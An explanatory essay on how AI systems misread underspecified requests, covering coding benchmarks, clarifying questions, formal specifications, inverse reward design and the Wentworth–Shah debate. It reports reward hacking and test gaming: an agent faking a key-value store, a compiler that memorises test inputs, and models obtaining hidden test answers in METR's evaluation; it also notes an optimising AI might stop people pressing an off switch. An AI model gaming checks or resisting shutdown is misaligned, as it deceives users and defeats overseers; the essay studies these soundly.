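Software was designed to infer what users meant long before language models existed. In the late 1960s Warren Teitelman added a feature called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", to a version of the programming language Lisp. It corrected spelling mistakes and other small typing errors. In a story from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, a user tried to delete his backup files, which all had names ending in a dollar sign. He had none, so DWIM treated the command as a request to delete every file and started deleting them. A wrong spelling correction is easy to undo, but a deleted file or a credit card charge is harder to reverse.

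### Ten identical answers

DWIM at least displayed its assumption. Some researchers try to get a similar warning from language models by giving a model the same request several times and running the programs it writes. If the programs behave differently, the request probably has more than one reading. Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that the programs often behave the same even when the request has more than one reading.

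In one example, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Each time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a program that returns the largest number, but the tests that came with the problem require the largest whole number. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "cat", the model's programs return 7.5, while the correct answer under the tests is 3. Both readings are reasonable, but the model's repeated answers don't reveal the second one.

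Richter and Papadakis call this *semantic collapse*, and call it detrimental when the single reading is wrong. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, usually with ten samples per task. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong for roughly one task in ten. When the descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the rate rose to between 23% and 55%.

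On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the figure was between 18% and 32% with the original descriptions, and removing information barely changed it. Those descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which make up for some of what is missing. The problems are also hard, so a model may repeat the same wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the wording.

Ten matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a model gives some other reading with probability ε each time. The chance that *k* samples all miss it is

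(1 − ε)^*k*.

With ε = 0.26 and *k* = 10, this is about 0.05. So ten identical programs rule out, with 95% confidence, only other readings that the model produces more than about 26% of the time. Lowering that 26% to 1% takes about 300 samples, which would raise the cost for 378 MBPP problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about $13 to $391. Even then, a developer would know only that the model rarely produces another reading. All 300 programs come from the same sentence, so they can't recover a distinction that the sentence has lost.

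Settling on one reading can be reasonable. If most people who ask for the maximum value want the largest number, a model that always writes code for that reading will be right more often than one that alternates between readings. But people who meant something else get a wrong program and no warning.

*Research agents*, which search the web and write reports with citations, can mislead people in a similar way. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) made detailed research questions less specific by removing limits such as a time or place, replacing technical terms with everyday words, or deleting the user's preferences. In a question about the risk of a type of brain haemorrhage, for example, "NSAIDs" became "pain relievers". The researchers gave both versions of each question to the agents DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools.

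Reports based on the vaguer questions covered less of what the original questions asked for, especially when the vaguer versions left out limits or technical terms. But for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the sources supported the claims about as well as in reports based on the original questions. A reader could therefore check every citation and not notice that the report answered a broader question than the one she had in mind.

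The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, their reports then lost more quality than reports from agents that showed no sign of noticing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the more serious gaps, so the difference doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse.

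### Asking the user

An agent can also ask the user what is missing. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1-mini, which asked a question whenever its sample programs disagreed. A second model, which had the right answer, played the user. GPT-4.1-mini solved 36.4% of the ambiguous MBPP problems without asking questions, 46.8% after asking one and 51.3% after asking several. With the original descriptions, it solved 75.8%.

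The model stopped asking questions once its sample programs agreed, but for 48.7% of the problems they agreed on a wrong program. This happened partly because the questions came from differences between those programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they handle an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead trained a small model to ask questions that would help with the task and that users could answer. They took real bug reports and had GPT-5 rewrite them without some of the details. A coding agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs when given the original reports and 23.7% when given the rewritten ones. In a separate test on such rewritten reports, the agent fixed 36.8% after the trained model asked its questions. GPT-5's questions helped about as much, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 per report, compared with 3.0 for the trained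 model.

Extra questions often didn't improve results, and sometimes made them worse, because the answers added irrelevant material. Ordinary users also couldn't have answered many of the questions. Someone who reports a fault can say which web address appears in the error message, but probably can't describe the internal state of the cache manager. Real users may have less information and less patience than the simulated user in this study, which had the complete report to read from and never tired of answering.

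### What the user doesn't know yet

Suppose the agent asks the person with the failing checkout, "Do timed-out payments go through?" He will probably say no, because he asked for a retry module believing that they don't. Asking him can reveal only what he knows or believes, so an agent that trusted his mistaken answer would be more confident in the wrong design. In the tasks that Liu and colleagues built, the simulated user answered only from its current understanding, so the agent had to get the missing facts from the project.

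The agent might still have helped by asking the user what must never happen. He might well have said that nobody should pay twice, because he would have recognised a double charge as a disaster even without knowing what was in the logs. The agent could also have read the logs first, told him that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, and asked what he wanted to do about them.

People may also not know what they want until they see a result. Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers rewrote a question after reading an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information. Of those, 45% added a limit such as a period or population, 37% added a technical term, and 33% added a preference about the answer. The sample contains only questions that people chose to rewrite, so it can't show how often rewriting is necessary. It also can't separate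 people who had left out something they knew from people who learned it from the answer, such as a technical term they hadn't met before.

Judging an example is often easier than listing criteria in advance. A manager who asks for a monthly sales report may not think about refunds until she sees a total that looks too high. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this *criteria drift*: people need criteria to judge a model's output, but judging the output also changes their criteria. Some of the 17 messages in an average coding session may therefore state requirements that the user couldn't have given at the start.

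A rough draft can be a good way to find these requirements, as long as it is easy to throw away. The manager can reject a sales report in a minute, but the retry module should run on test payments first.

### Writing out what must never happen

Developers can also try to think of more requirements before the model starts. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested this with 72 people who had studied requirements engineering. Each used ChatGPT-4o to write a Python program, such as one that suggests free meeting times. One group wrote prompts however they liked. Another group first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third group had a longer template that also covered what must always be true, what must never happen, and what to do about unusual cases and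 ties.

| Preparation | Average failures on 33 hidden tests | Predicted minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | +23 points |
| Short template | 19.7 | +6 points |
| Long template | 11.4 | −22 points |

The short template reduced failures by 8.7% and the long one by 47.2%. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The groups differed clearly in a simple comparison, but the long template's effect was no longer statistically significant in a model that adjusted for the task and corrected for multiple comparisons.

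In Onagh and Nayebi's study, people with the long template misjudged their programs by as much as people with no template, but they underestimated them instead of overestimating them. Underestimating is safer, since they would probably test more, although it can also waste time. These results support a narrower claim than Onagh and Nayebi's conclusion that explicit specifications improve people's judgement of generated code.

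These results don't necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that models follow long lists less reliably, because a template can help a person discover requirements even if the model then misses a few of them. Templates take work to fill in, though, and they can't help with a condition the writer still doesn't think of.

### Tests that the user approves

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) proposes having models translate a request into statements a computer can check, and asking the user to confirm them. One example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Applied to 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, it could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Most people would miss the ambiguity in the wording but could tell which list they wanted if they saw both.

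TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, looks for examples of this kind. It has a language model write several programs for the same request and finds inputs on which their results differ. It then shows the user one of these inputs with a possible result and asks whether the result is right. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats.

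In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-generated code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%, and they found the work less mentally demanding. The user has to answer a few yes-or-no questions, and the approved tests remain in the project, where they can catch mistakes after later changes. But the sample was small, and the developers worked on short benchmark problems rather than a large existing program.

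Semantic collapse is a weakness for TiCoder too. If every program returns 7.5 as the maximum of 3, 7.5 and "cat", TiCoder has no disagreement to ask the user about. It could still show the user that result, but nothing would single out that input from thousands of others. Generating many different versions of a large program also takes a lot of computation, as Lahiri acknowledges.

### Proofs

A test checks one input, while a *formal specification* can cover every possible input, and a program called a verifier can sometimes prove that the code always meets it. For the second reading of "remove duplicates", the specification would require that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the original list is in the result. Lahiri describes a system that turned written descriptions of 20 network formats into specifications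 and code that provably follows them. In another study he cites, language models wrote conditions that a program's output should meet, and these conditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects.

A formal specification can itself be incomplete in ways that are hard to see. Expert reviewers labeled an AI-written specification "strong". It was for a program that finds the elements two lists share, and it required that every element of the result be in both lists and that none appear twice. A program that always returns an empty list meets both conditions. The specification also needed to require that every shared element be in the result.

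An automatic check exposed the omission. It takes an example with a known correct answer, changes the answer, and tests whether the specification rejects the changed version. Here, the specification accepts an empty list in place of the correct answer. But somebody has to supply the correct answer first, and Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. For users who can't read formal logic, a few examples may be the only practical way to do that.

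As with the braking software, a proof doesn't correct a false belief about the world. A verifier could prove that a retry module tries again after every timeout and stops after three attempts. The module would meet that specification and still charge some customers three times. A proof may well be worth the effort for someone writing a network parser, where the format is public and a small error can let an attacker in. But the person with the failing checkout would get more from an agent that reads the logs.

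### When the test is wrong

A test is also a specification, and its author can leave out a condition or add one that nobody requested. As with the mixed list, a model can then follow the description and still fail the test.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, has many faulty tests. It consists of 500 reports of real software problems, each with tests to check whether an agent has solved it. Experts screened the reports for missing information when they assembled the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to accounts by Epoch AI and The Decoder, at least 59.4% of those problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

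That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The auditors looked at problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. A flawed test might require a particular function name that the report never mentions, so an agent could repair the fault, choose another name and get no credit. The auditors also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so some passes may reflect memory rather than skill.

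The same doubt applies to studies of incomplete instructions, because researchers have to decide what the missing requirements were. Onagh and Nayebi based their hidden tests partly on "plausible domain rules". The meeting task requires times within "typical working hours", so someone who assumes a day from eight to six could fail a test that assumes nine to five. Some of the failures they counted may therefore be reasonable disagreements about the requirements. Such disagreements are less likely in the study by Liu and colleagues, who had experts check that the evidence in each project pointed to a single required behaviour.

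Companies also use tests to train coding agents, rewarding a model when its program passes. If a test rejects correct programs or accepts wrong ones, the model may learn to pass the test instead of doing what the user wants, a form of *reward hacking*.

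## A measured objective under strong optimisation

A *key-value store* is a simple database that saves each value under a name, or key, and returns the value when given that key. Researchers at Berkeley had an AI agent speed one up, and the agent raised its throughput (the number of requests it can handle per second) about sixfold. The new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated them by a predictable rule, so the program kept only the number the rule started from and recalculated each value on request. It would have lost any data that didn't follow the rule, such as a shop's orders.

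### Two gaps

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) uses this case to explain how a program can pass its tests and still be useless. It describes software development as a loop in which a developer or agent writes a program, an evaluator such as a test suite checks it, and the developer or agent revises it until the evaluator accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against the written requirements, using a simplified model of the environment where the program will run.

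Krentsel and colleagues use *requirement gap* for a difference between what people want and the written requirements, and *model gap* for a difference between the real world and the model of the environment. The false assumption about landing gear at Warsaw was a model gap.

Nobody had written down that the key-value store must keep whatever values its users supply, and Krentsel and colleagues say that few people would think to ("certainly we didn't!"). The benchmark's values were also predictable, unlike real customers' orders, so the store could recalculate them instead of keeping them. Unpredictable test values would have blocked this shortcut but left the requirement unstated. Writing down the requirement would not have been enough on its own, because a test with predictable values can't distinguish a stored value from a recalculated one.

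A gap in the objective can cause a failure on its own, without any mistake about the environment. In another case the paper describes, an optimiser had to balance the load among the "experts", or specialised parts, of an AI model. It improved its score by sending no work to some of them, because the objective didn't require every expert to be served.

A false acceptance occurs when the evaluator accepts a program that would violate people's intent under some real condition. Krentsel and colleagues define *reward hacking* as a false acceptance that happens because the search for a better score selects a program that benefits from one of these gaps. Accepting a program with a timing bug that the tests missed by chance is a false acceptance but not reward hacking. If an agent removes the safeguards against timing bugs to make the program faster, and the test workload is too light to expose the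 problem, it is reward hacking. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone.

Searching harder makes it more likely that a program exploiting a gap in the objective will be found. Suppose one candidate program in 1,000 exploits a gap and scores better than any honest program. A developer who tries five candidates has about a 0.5% chance of finding one. An agent that tries 5,000 has about a 99% chance, and it will keep the exploit because it scores best. Human developers also tend to know things that the requirements omit, so an experienced engineer would probably have rejected a store that stored nothing, however fast it was.

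Better tests can't guarantee that the gaps are closed, because tests are based on the same requirements and the same model. Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for tightly bounded problems. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255, has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so an engineer can check every sum. But this checks only the arithmetic, and an adder that gets every sum right may still overheat.

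In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program instead circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared, and scored 20% higher on average than human players.

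### More of one thing and less of another

The boat and the key-value store are only examples, and optimising an incomplete objective often works well enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it eventually does harm. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
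- Resources are limited, so at some point increasing one attribute means reducing another.
- The objective counts only some of the attributes, and rises whenever one of those increases.
- The optimiser keeps going until the objective is as high as it can be, or rises without limit if there is no maximum.

The first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the process would not have converged, because the optimiser could still raise the objective by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes.

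Suppose a manager's team has 100 hours to spend on a program. They spend *x* hours on speed and *y* hours on reliability, so *x* + *y* = 100. The manager values both, with diminishing returns, and her utility is √*x* + √*y*. But she measures only speed, so she rewards the team for increasing *x*.

| Hours on speed (the objective) | Hours on reliability | Manager's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
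| 30 | 70 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first, optimising the incomplete objective helps. When only 10 hours go to speed, moving one hour from reliability to speed gains about 0.15 units of utility and loses about 0.05. Her utility peaks at 50 hours on speed. Beyond 90, the manager is worse off than when she started, although the number she measures has risen the whole time. If she had checked after moving the first 20 hours, she would have seen both the objective and her utility rise, and might have concluded that speed was a good measure.

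The key-value store fits this pattern because saving values takes memory and time that could otherwise go towards speed. The health algorithm also used an incomplete measure, cost instead of need, but it only predicted costs and didn't search for ways to raise them.

### When the assumptions fail

Optimising an objective that omits something valuable can still leave the person no worse off. Suppose company policy requires at least 20 hours on reliability. The team will then stop at 80 hours on speed, which gives the manager a utility of 13.4, up from 12.6. With a minimum of 10 hours she breaks even, and with a lower minimum she ends up worse off. This is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem guarantees harm only if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

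How bad the result can get also depends on what the person values. In the example, her utility never falls below 10. If it were log *x* + log *y*, it would fall without limit as the hours on reliability approached zero. That function would suit a product such as a pacemaker, where no amount of speed makes up for having no reliability.

The trade-off also has to become unfavourable at some point. If every hour were worth the same to the manager wherever the team spent it, her utility would be *x* + *y*, which is always 100, so optimising speed alone would not lower it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some further mathematical conditions, the harmful pattern can arise from diminishing returns or from attributes becoming harder to increase as they grow.

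The two attributes don't always compete. Speed can improve without any loss of reliability if the team has idle hours or finds a simpler design that improves both. The theorem describes what happens after gains like these run out. A weak optimiser may never get that far, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among several papers on reducing risk by limiting optimisation power. Stopping the team at 50 hours would be ideal here, but the manager can't tell from the speed figure that the team should stop then.

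The paper considers two remedies. The first is to forbid the optimiser to change anything the objective doesn't mention. Every gain in the objective would then be a real gain, but the optimiser would have to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed. In the manager's case, the rule would also block the useful changes, because every hour is already in use and the team can't spend another hour on speed without taking it from reliability.

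The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. The manager could reward speed while an extra hour on speed is worth more to her than one on reliability, then stop or switch to reliability at 50. This works in the model if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with the person's corrections. In Wiener's bottle factory, the correction could come too late, because the owner might go bankrupt before he learned that production should have stopped. The manager must also notice that reliability is falling, even though she doesn't measure it.

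### Treating the objective as evidence

An optimiser could also treat its objective as possibly incomplete. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the reward she intended, given the situations she had in mind. Developers apply a similar idea when they tell coding agents to treat instructions as evidence of intent.

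In the paper's main example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that have only dirt, grass and the target. The robot then encounters a map with lava. Alice never gave lava a penalty because she never thought of it, so a robot that follows her reward literally may drive through it.

The method starts with a model of how Alice chose her reward. Let *w* be the weights she intended for each feature, such as −1 for every step, and let *s* be the weights she actually wrote down. Let *f*(*s*) be the average number of steps, grass squares and so on that the robot would encounter in Alice's *test* maps if it followed *s*. Multiplying each count by its intended weight and adding the results gives *w*·*f*(*s*), which is how well the robot would have done by Alice's real standards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more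 likely to write down a reward if it would have led to good results on those maps:

P(*s* | *w*) ∝ exp(β *w*·*f*(*s*)).

The number β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. If it is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is large, she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then turns the question round, from what Alice would write to what she meant:

P(*w* | *s*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·*f*(*s*)) / *Z*(*w*).

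Here P(*w*) is how plausible the intended weights were before the robot saw Alice's reward, and *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward she could have written.

The test maps have no lava, so the lava count in *f*(*s*) is zero whatever reward Alice writes. Changing the intended weight for lava therefore changes neither the exponential term nor *Z*(*w*), and the robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward. The robot does learn about grass, because a different weight for grass would have changed its route on the test maps.

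The robot may still cross the lava even if it is uncertain about the reward for doing so. Suppose it can take a four-step route with one step across lava, or an eight-step detour. Each step subtracts 1 from its reward, and the robot thinks crossing the lava is equally likely to add 1, 0 or −10. The average of these is −3, so the short route has an expected reward of −7, compared with −8 for the detour. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. The short route's reward is then −14, so the robot takes the detour.

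The researchers tested this in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The maps used to design the reward had no lava, but lava covered about 5% of the later maps. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward. This also held when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. A classifier with no category for lava will sometimes label it as a target.

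Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the method to how people interpret what others say. Alice is like the speaker in Frank and Goodman's game with the blue square, and the robot is like a listener who asks why the speaker chose those words. A listener who thought Alice had considered lava would conclude from her silence that she didn't mind it. The robot avoids that mistake because it knows which maps she had in mind.

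### What inverse reward design can't correct

The same caution makes the robot miss good opportunities. If the unfamiliar square is a pot of gold, the robot will avoid it too, because it can't tell from Alice's reward whether gold is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots would have to ask their designers about such cases.

They also tested only simple rewards, made by adding up weighted features. The method can't find an intended reward that isn't among those the robot considers possible. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, still gives the written reward this simple form but allows the intended one to be more complicated. Calculating the probabilities remains difficult, because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under many rewards. The model of Alice also treats her errors as independent, although a designer who forgets lava may well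 forget every other hot surface for the same reason.

Inverse reward design also assumes that Alice can foresee what her reward will lead to on the maps she tested. That assumption would have been wrong in CoastRunners. The lagoon was part of the game that OpenAI's researchers chose, so an agent that assumed they understood how their reward would work there would conclude that they wanted the boat to circle it. The agent that recalculated values also exploited a weakness in the benchmark its designers had given it. The method helps when the designer didn't consider a situation, but much less when she considered it and failed to foresee what her reward would lead to.

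### A measurement that depends on cheating

Reward hacking now makes it difficult to measure what AI models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to complete the task.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task didn't allow, rather than solving the task as expected. For example, the model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

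| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for someone who wants the work done. But this may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success treats an answer copied from the test environment as a solution. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

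METR judged that the model wasn't far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication. METR says that it understood the review to be about confidential information and that the review didn't change its conclusions.

### How often models exploit tests

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models realistic tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model had 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model with no exploits in all 75 could still have a true exploit rate of nearly 4%. The models tested were also older than GPT-5.6 Sol.

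Training seems to affect how often models use exploits. DeepSeek-V3 has the same basic design and initial training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. Its later training relied mainly on examples, while R1-Zero's used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. In 72% of the runs with exploits, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the shortcut, often presenting it as ordinary problem-solving.

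*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger programming jobs, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their code until it passed them. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real users would. A database might pass separate tests for joining two tables and for grouping rows, but fail when a query did both.

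All the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. One agent wrote a supposed 2,900-line compiler that only memorised the test inputs.

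That compiler is clearly reward hacking, but a low score on the hidden tests doesn't always indicate reward hacking. An agent can build two features properly and make an honest mistake when combining them, and Zhao and colleagues' measure would count that mistake in the same way. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary mistakes. Krentsel and colleagues would also classify most of these failures differently. The specification stated every requirement that the hidden tests checked, so the fault was in the visible tests, which didn't enforce the specification. They call this an *evaluation gap* and exclude it from reward hacking.

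Results also conflict on whether stronger models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changed coding tasks so that no honest program could pass, and found that stronger models generally cheated more. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, probably because honest work could succeed there and extra ability helped a model build the real program. In ImpossibleBench, extra ability could only help a model get round the tests. Thaman's results fit this explanation, since models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

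### Clearer instructions and fewer shortcuts

Better wording might prevent some of this. METR believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, but it doesn't say by how much. SpecBench suggests that clear requirements are not enough. Its specifications stated what the software had to do and warned that people would use the features together, yet agents working towards visible tests still produced programs that failed when the features were combined.

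The evidence for removing the shortcuts is stronger. When Thaman made the test environment harder to exploit, for example by removing access to files the task didn't need, exploits fell by 87.7%, from roughly 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before, so they evidently hadn't needed the shortcuts. But a developer can only remove a shortcut that someone has thought of, and the Berkeley researchers hadn't thought of recalculated values.

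For the key-value store, Krentsel and colleagues recommend writing down the missing requirement, testing with unpredictable values, and releasing the program to a small group of users first. A monitor could also check that each value the store returns matches the one that went in. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a system with an AI auditor that looks for faults in each new program and turns them into further tests. In 18 configurations, this system produced key-value stores that passed all the tests and were faster than the best existing product. Claude Code on its own either exploited the benchmark or produced a store that was 1.3 to 5.4 times slower.

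An AI auditor can miss an omission if it works from the same incomplete requirements as the agent it checks. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want people to remain responsible for deciding what counts as acceptable, and to revise the requirements when a program does something they didn't want.

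## The proposal that AI alignment is a translation problem

In *Alignment as Translation* (2020), the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that the central problem of AI alignment is putting what people want into a form a machine can act on, and that faster computers and more data won't solve it.

### What stays scarce when computing is cheap

Wentworth asks what would happen if computing power and information, which both keep getting cheaper, cost nothing. Software would then have an almost perfect model of the physical world, down to the molecules, and could predict nearly anything from it. Its users would still need some way to tell it what they wanted. He calls this an interface and expects it to become the bottleneck.

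People want things like healthy trees, but software that can simulate every molecule doesn't need trees in its model of the world, because treating a tree as a single object would only make its predictions less accurate. A gardener who asks the software to keep her oak alive has never had to decide whether the oak includes the fungus around its roots, the water moving up its trunk or the acorns on the lawn. Someone has to decide that before the software can check whether it is doing what she asked. Quine's linguist had a similar problem, because she couldn't be sure whether "gavagai" meant a rabbit or its undetached parts, but she had the same kind of eyes and brain as the speakers, and the software doesn't share these with the gardener.

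A commenter asked why an AI would think in molecules, since a system with limited computing power would probably learn about larger objects, as people do. Wentworth agreed that it often would. But its concepts would make translation easier only if they resembled ours, and he saw no reason to expect that unless the structure of the world leads any observer to the same concepts, as it may for trees but probably doesn't for "governorship".

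### Five ways to translate

Wentworth describes five ways of turning human concepts into something a machine can use, and compares each to translating from English into Korean.

| Method | In the analogy | The difficulty, according to Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| People translate by hand | Someone translates every sentence | It is slow and error-prone, and even "high-level" programming languages have no notion of an oak tree |
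| People use better tools | The translator gets a dictionary and a grammar checker | Someone must first define "tree" in terms of what a machine can observe, and anyone who could do that could probably automate the translation |
| People give examples | Someone points at trees and says "tree" to Korean speakers who don't know this is a language lesson | The machine may not generalise from the examples as people would |
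| People give rewards | Someone pays the Korean speakers whenever they happen to translate correctly | Someone has to check the translations, and knowing what to reward is no easier than saying what one wants |
| The AI translates | A Korean speaker learns English | The request "please learn this language" has to be in Korean |

Examples don't determine how a program should handle a new case. A program given a thousand photographs of trees still needs a rule for deciding whether a bonsai counts, and that rule is itself a specification. Wentworth doubts that whoever wrote the rule expressed what people mean by a good generalisation, which is another high-level idea that needs translating.

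He considers a reward check in which one group translates a text into Korean, another translates it back into English, and both get paid if the result matches the original. The groups could pass by spelling out the English words in Korean letters, a simple case of reward hacking. Honest translators can also pass with a poor translation. If Henry Williams had translated his own *kāwanatanga* back into English, he might well have written "sovereignty", which would have matched the original.

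Wentworth expects that AI will eventually do the translating. This would make the problem much smaller, because people would have to translate only one request themselves, the request for help, and could teach the rest with examples. But the AI can't help with that first request, because it can't recognize that anyone wants help until it understands the request. If people mistranslate that request, nothing they do afterwards will work.

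Language models seem to have got past this step by learning English from predicting text, without anyone having to ask them in a language they already knew. Liu and colleagues found that it also helps to tell coding agents to treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs. Wentworth would still distinguish between a system that has a good model of what people want and one whose programming makes it do what they want.

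### Rare errors and the off switch

Rohin Shah reviewed the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, which he edited. He liked the idea but doubted that translation was the central problem. If bad translation were the main danger, he argued in the comments on *Alignment as Translation*, people could make AI systems act slowly and give them an undo button, much as nuclear power plants have ways to shut down. These precautions fail against an AI that is optimising for something, because it might stop anyone from pressing the button.

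Wentworth replied that optimisation is enough to make an AI dangerous, but isn't necessary. A nuclear missile silo with a confusing control panel is dangerous, although the silo has no goals. An AI that can make large, irreversible changes faster than anyone can react would be dangerous in the same way if it surprised its users as often as current systems do. He also thought that "slow" would be too restrictive, because it means leaving a person time to double-check everything. "Reversible" would need translating too, since a timber company may count a felled and replanted forest as restored when a birdwatcher would not.

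Shah estimated that slow, reversible systems would eliminate about 95% of the problems. People could start with simple tasks that are quick to check, fix the errors, and then use the improved system to help design a better one, which might eliminate 99% of them. He thought the economic cost would be bearable.

Wentworth compared this to using a dictionary that is 95% accurate to ask a Korean friend for help. The request may come out slightly wrong, and the dictionary can't show where. The questions "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" and "What should I say if I want to convey this?" usually get the same answer, but a sentence that works for the friend may not work for a foreigner. Improving the dictionary takes some independent source of correct translations. Shah answered that people get one by trying things and seeing whether the system did what they wanted. If everything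 goes wrong, they unplug it and start again. He admitted this seemed to mean that nobody could ask for anything completely new without a person there to check. That seemed wrong to him, but he couldn't say why.

Trial and error works badly for rare mistakes. Suppose a system misunderstands one request in 10,000. Developers who test it on 1,000 requests have about a 90% chance of seeing no misunderstanding. If people send it a million requests a day, it will misunderstand about 100 of them.

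How much this matters depends on what the rare cases are worth. Wentworth thought they held most of the value and most of the risk, so eliminating 95% of the problems might yield less than 10% of the value, or even less than 1%. A system that limited would be little help in designing its successor, so the gains might shrink, with the share of problems eliminated rising from 95% to 96% and then to 96.5%. Shah expected faster progress but said he had no good argument for it. Neither had measurements, and the answer probably varies by task. For example, 95% accuracy gives a menu translator most of the value of a perfect one but leaves a system that sets drug doses with almost none.

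Optimisation also changes how often a rare case comes up, since an agent searching for the highest score may seek out errors that seemed negligible in testing. But Wentworth pointed out that if a system doesn't optimise, its developers may not discover the gaps in a specification until later, because the system doesn't search for them. The two men's disagreements are therefore connected, and Shah's plan is safest for a system that doesn't optimise and whose rare errors are mild.

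### Translations that nobody can check

In 2020 Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a case that isolates the problem of checking. Suppose people have plenty of text in English and in Klingon, here an alien language, but no translations between them and no one who speaks both. They train a language model on the text until it is fluent in both languages. The model should then be able to translate, at least roughly. Where English has no equivalent for a word, it could explain that the word means a small animal, perhaps something like a frog. Christiano asked how anyone could train the model to translate as well as it can.

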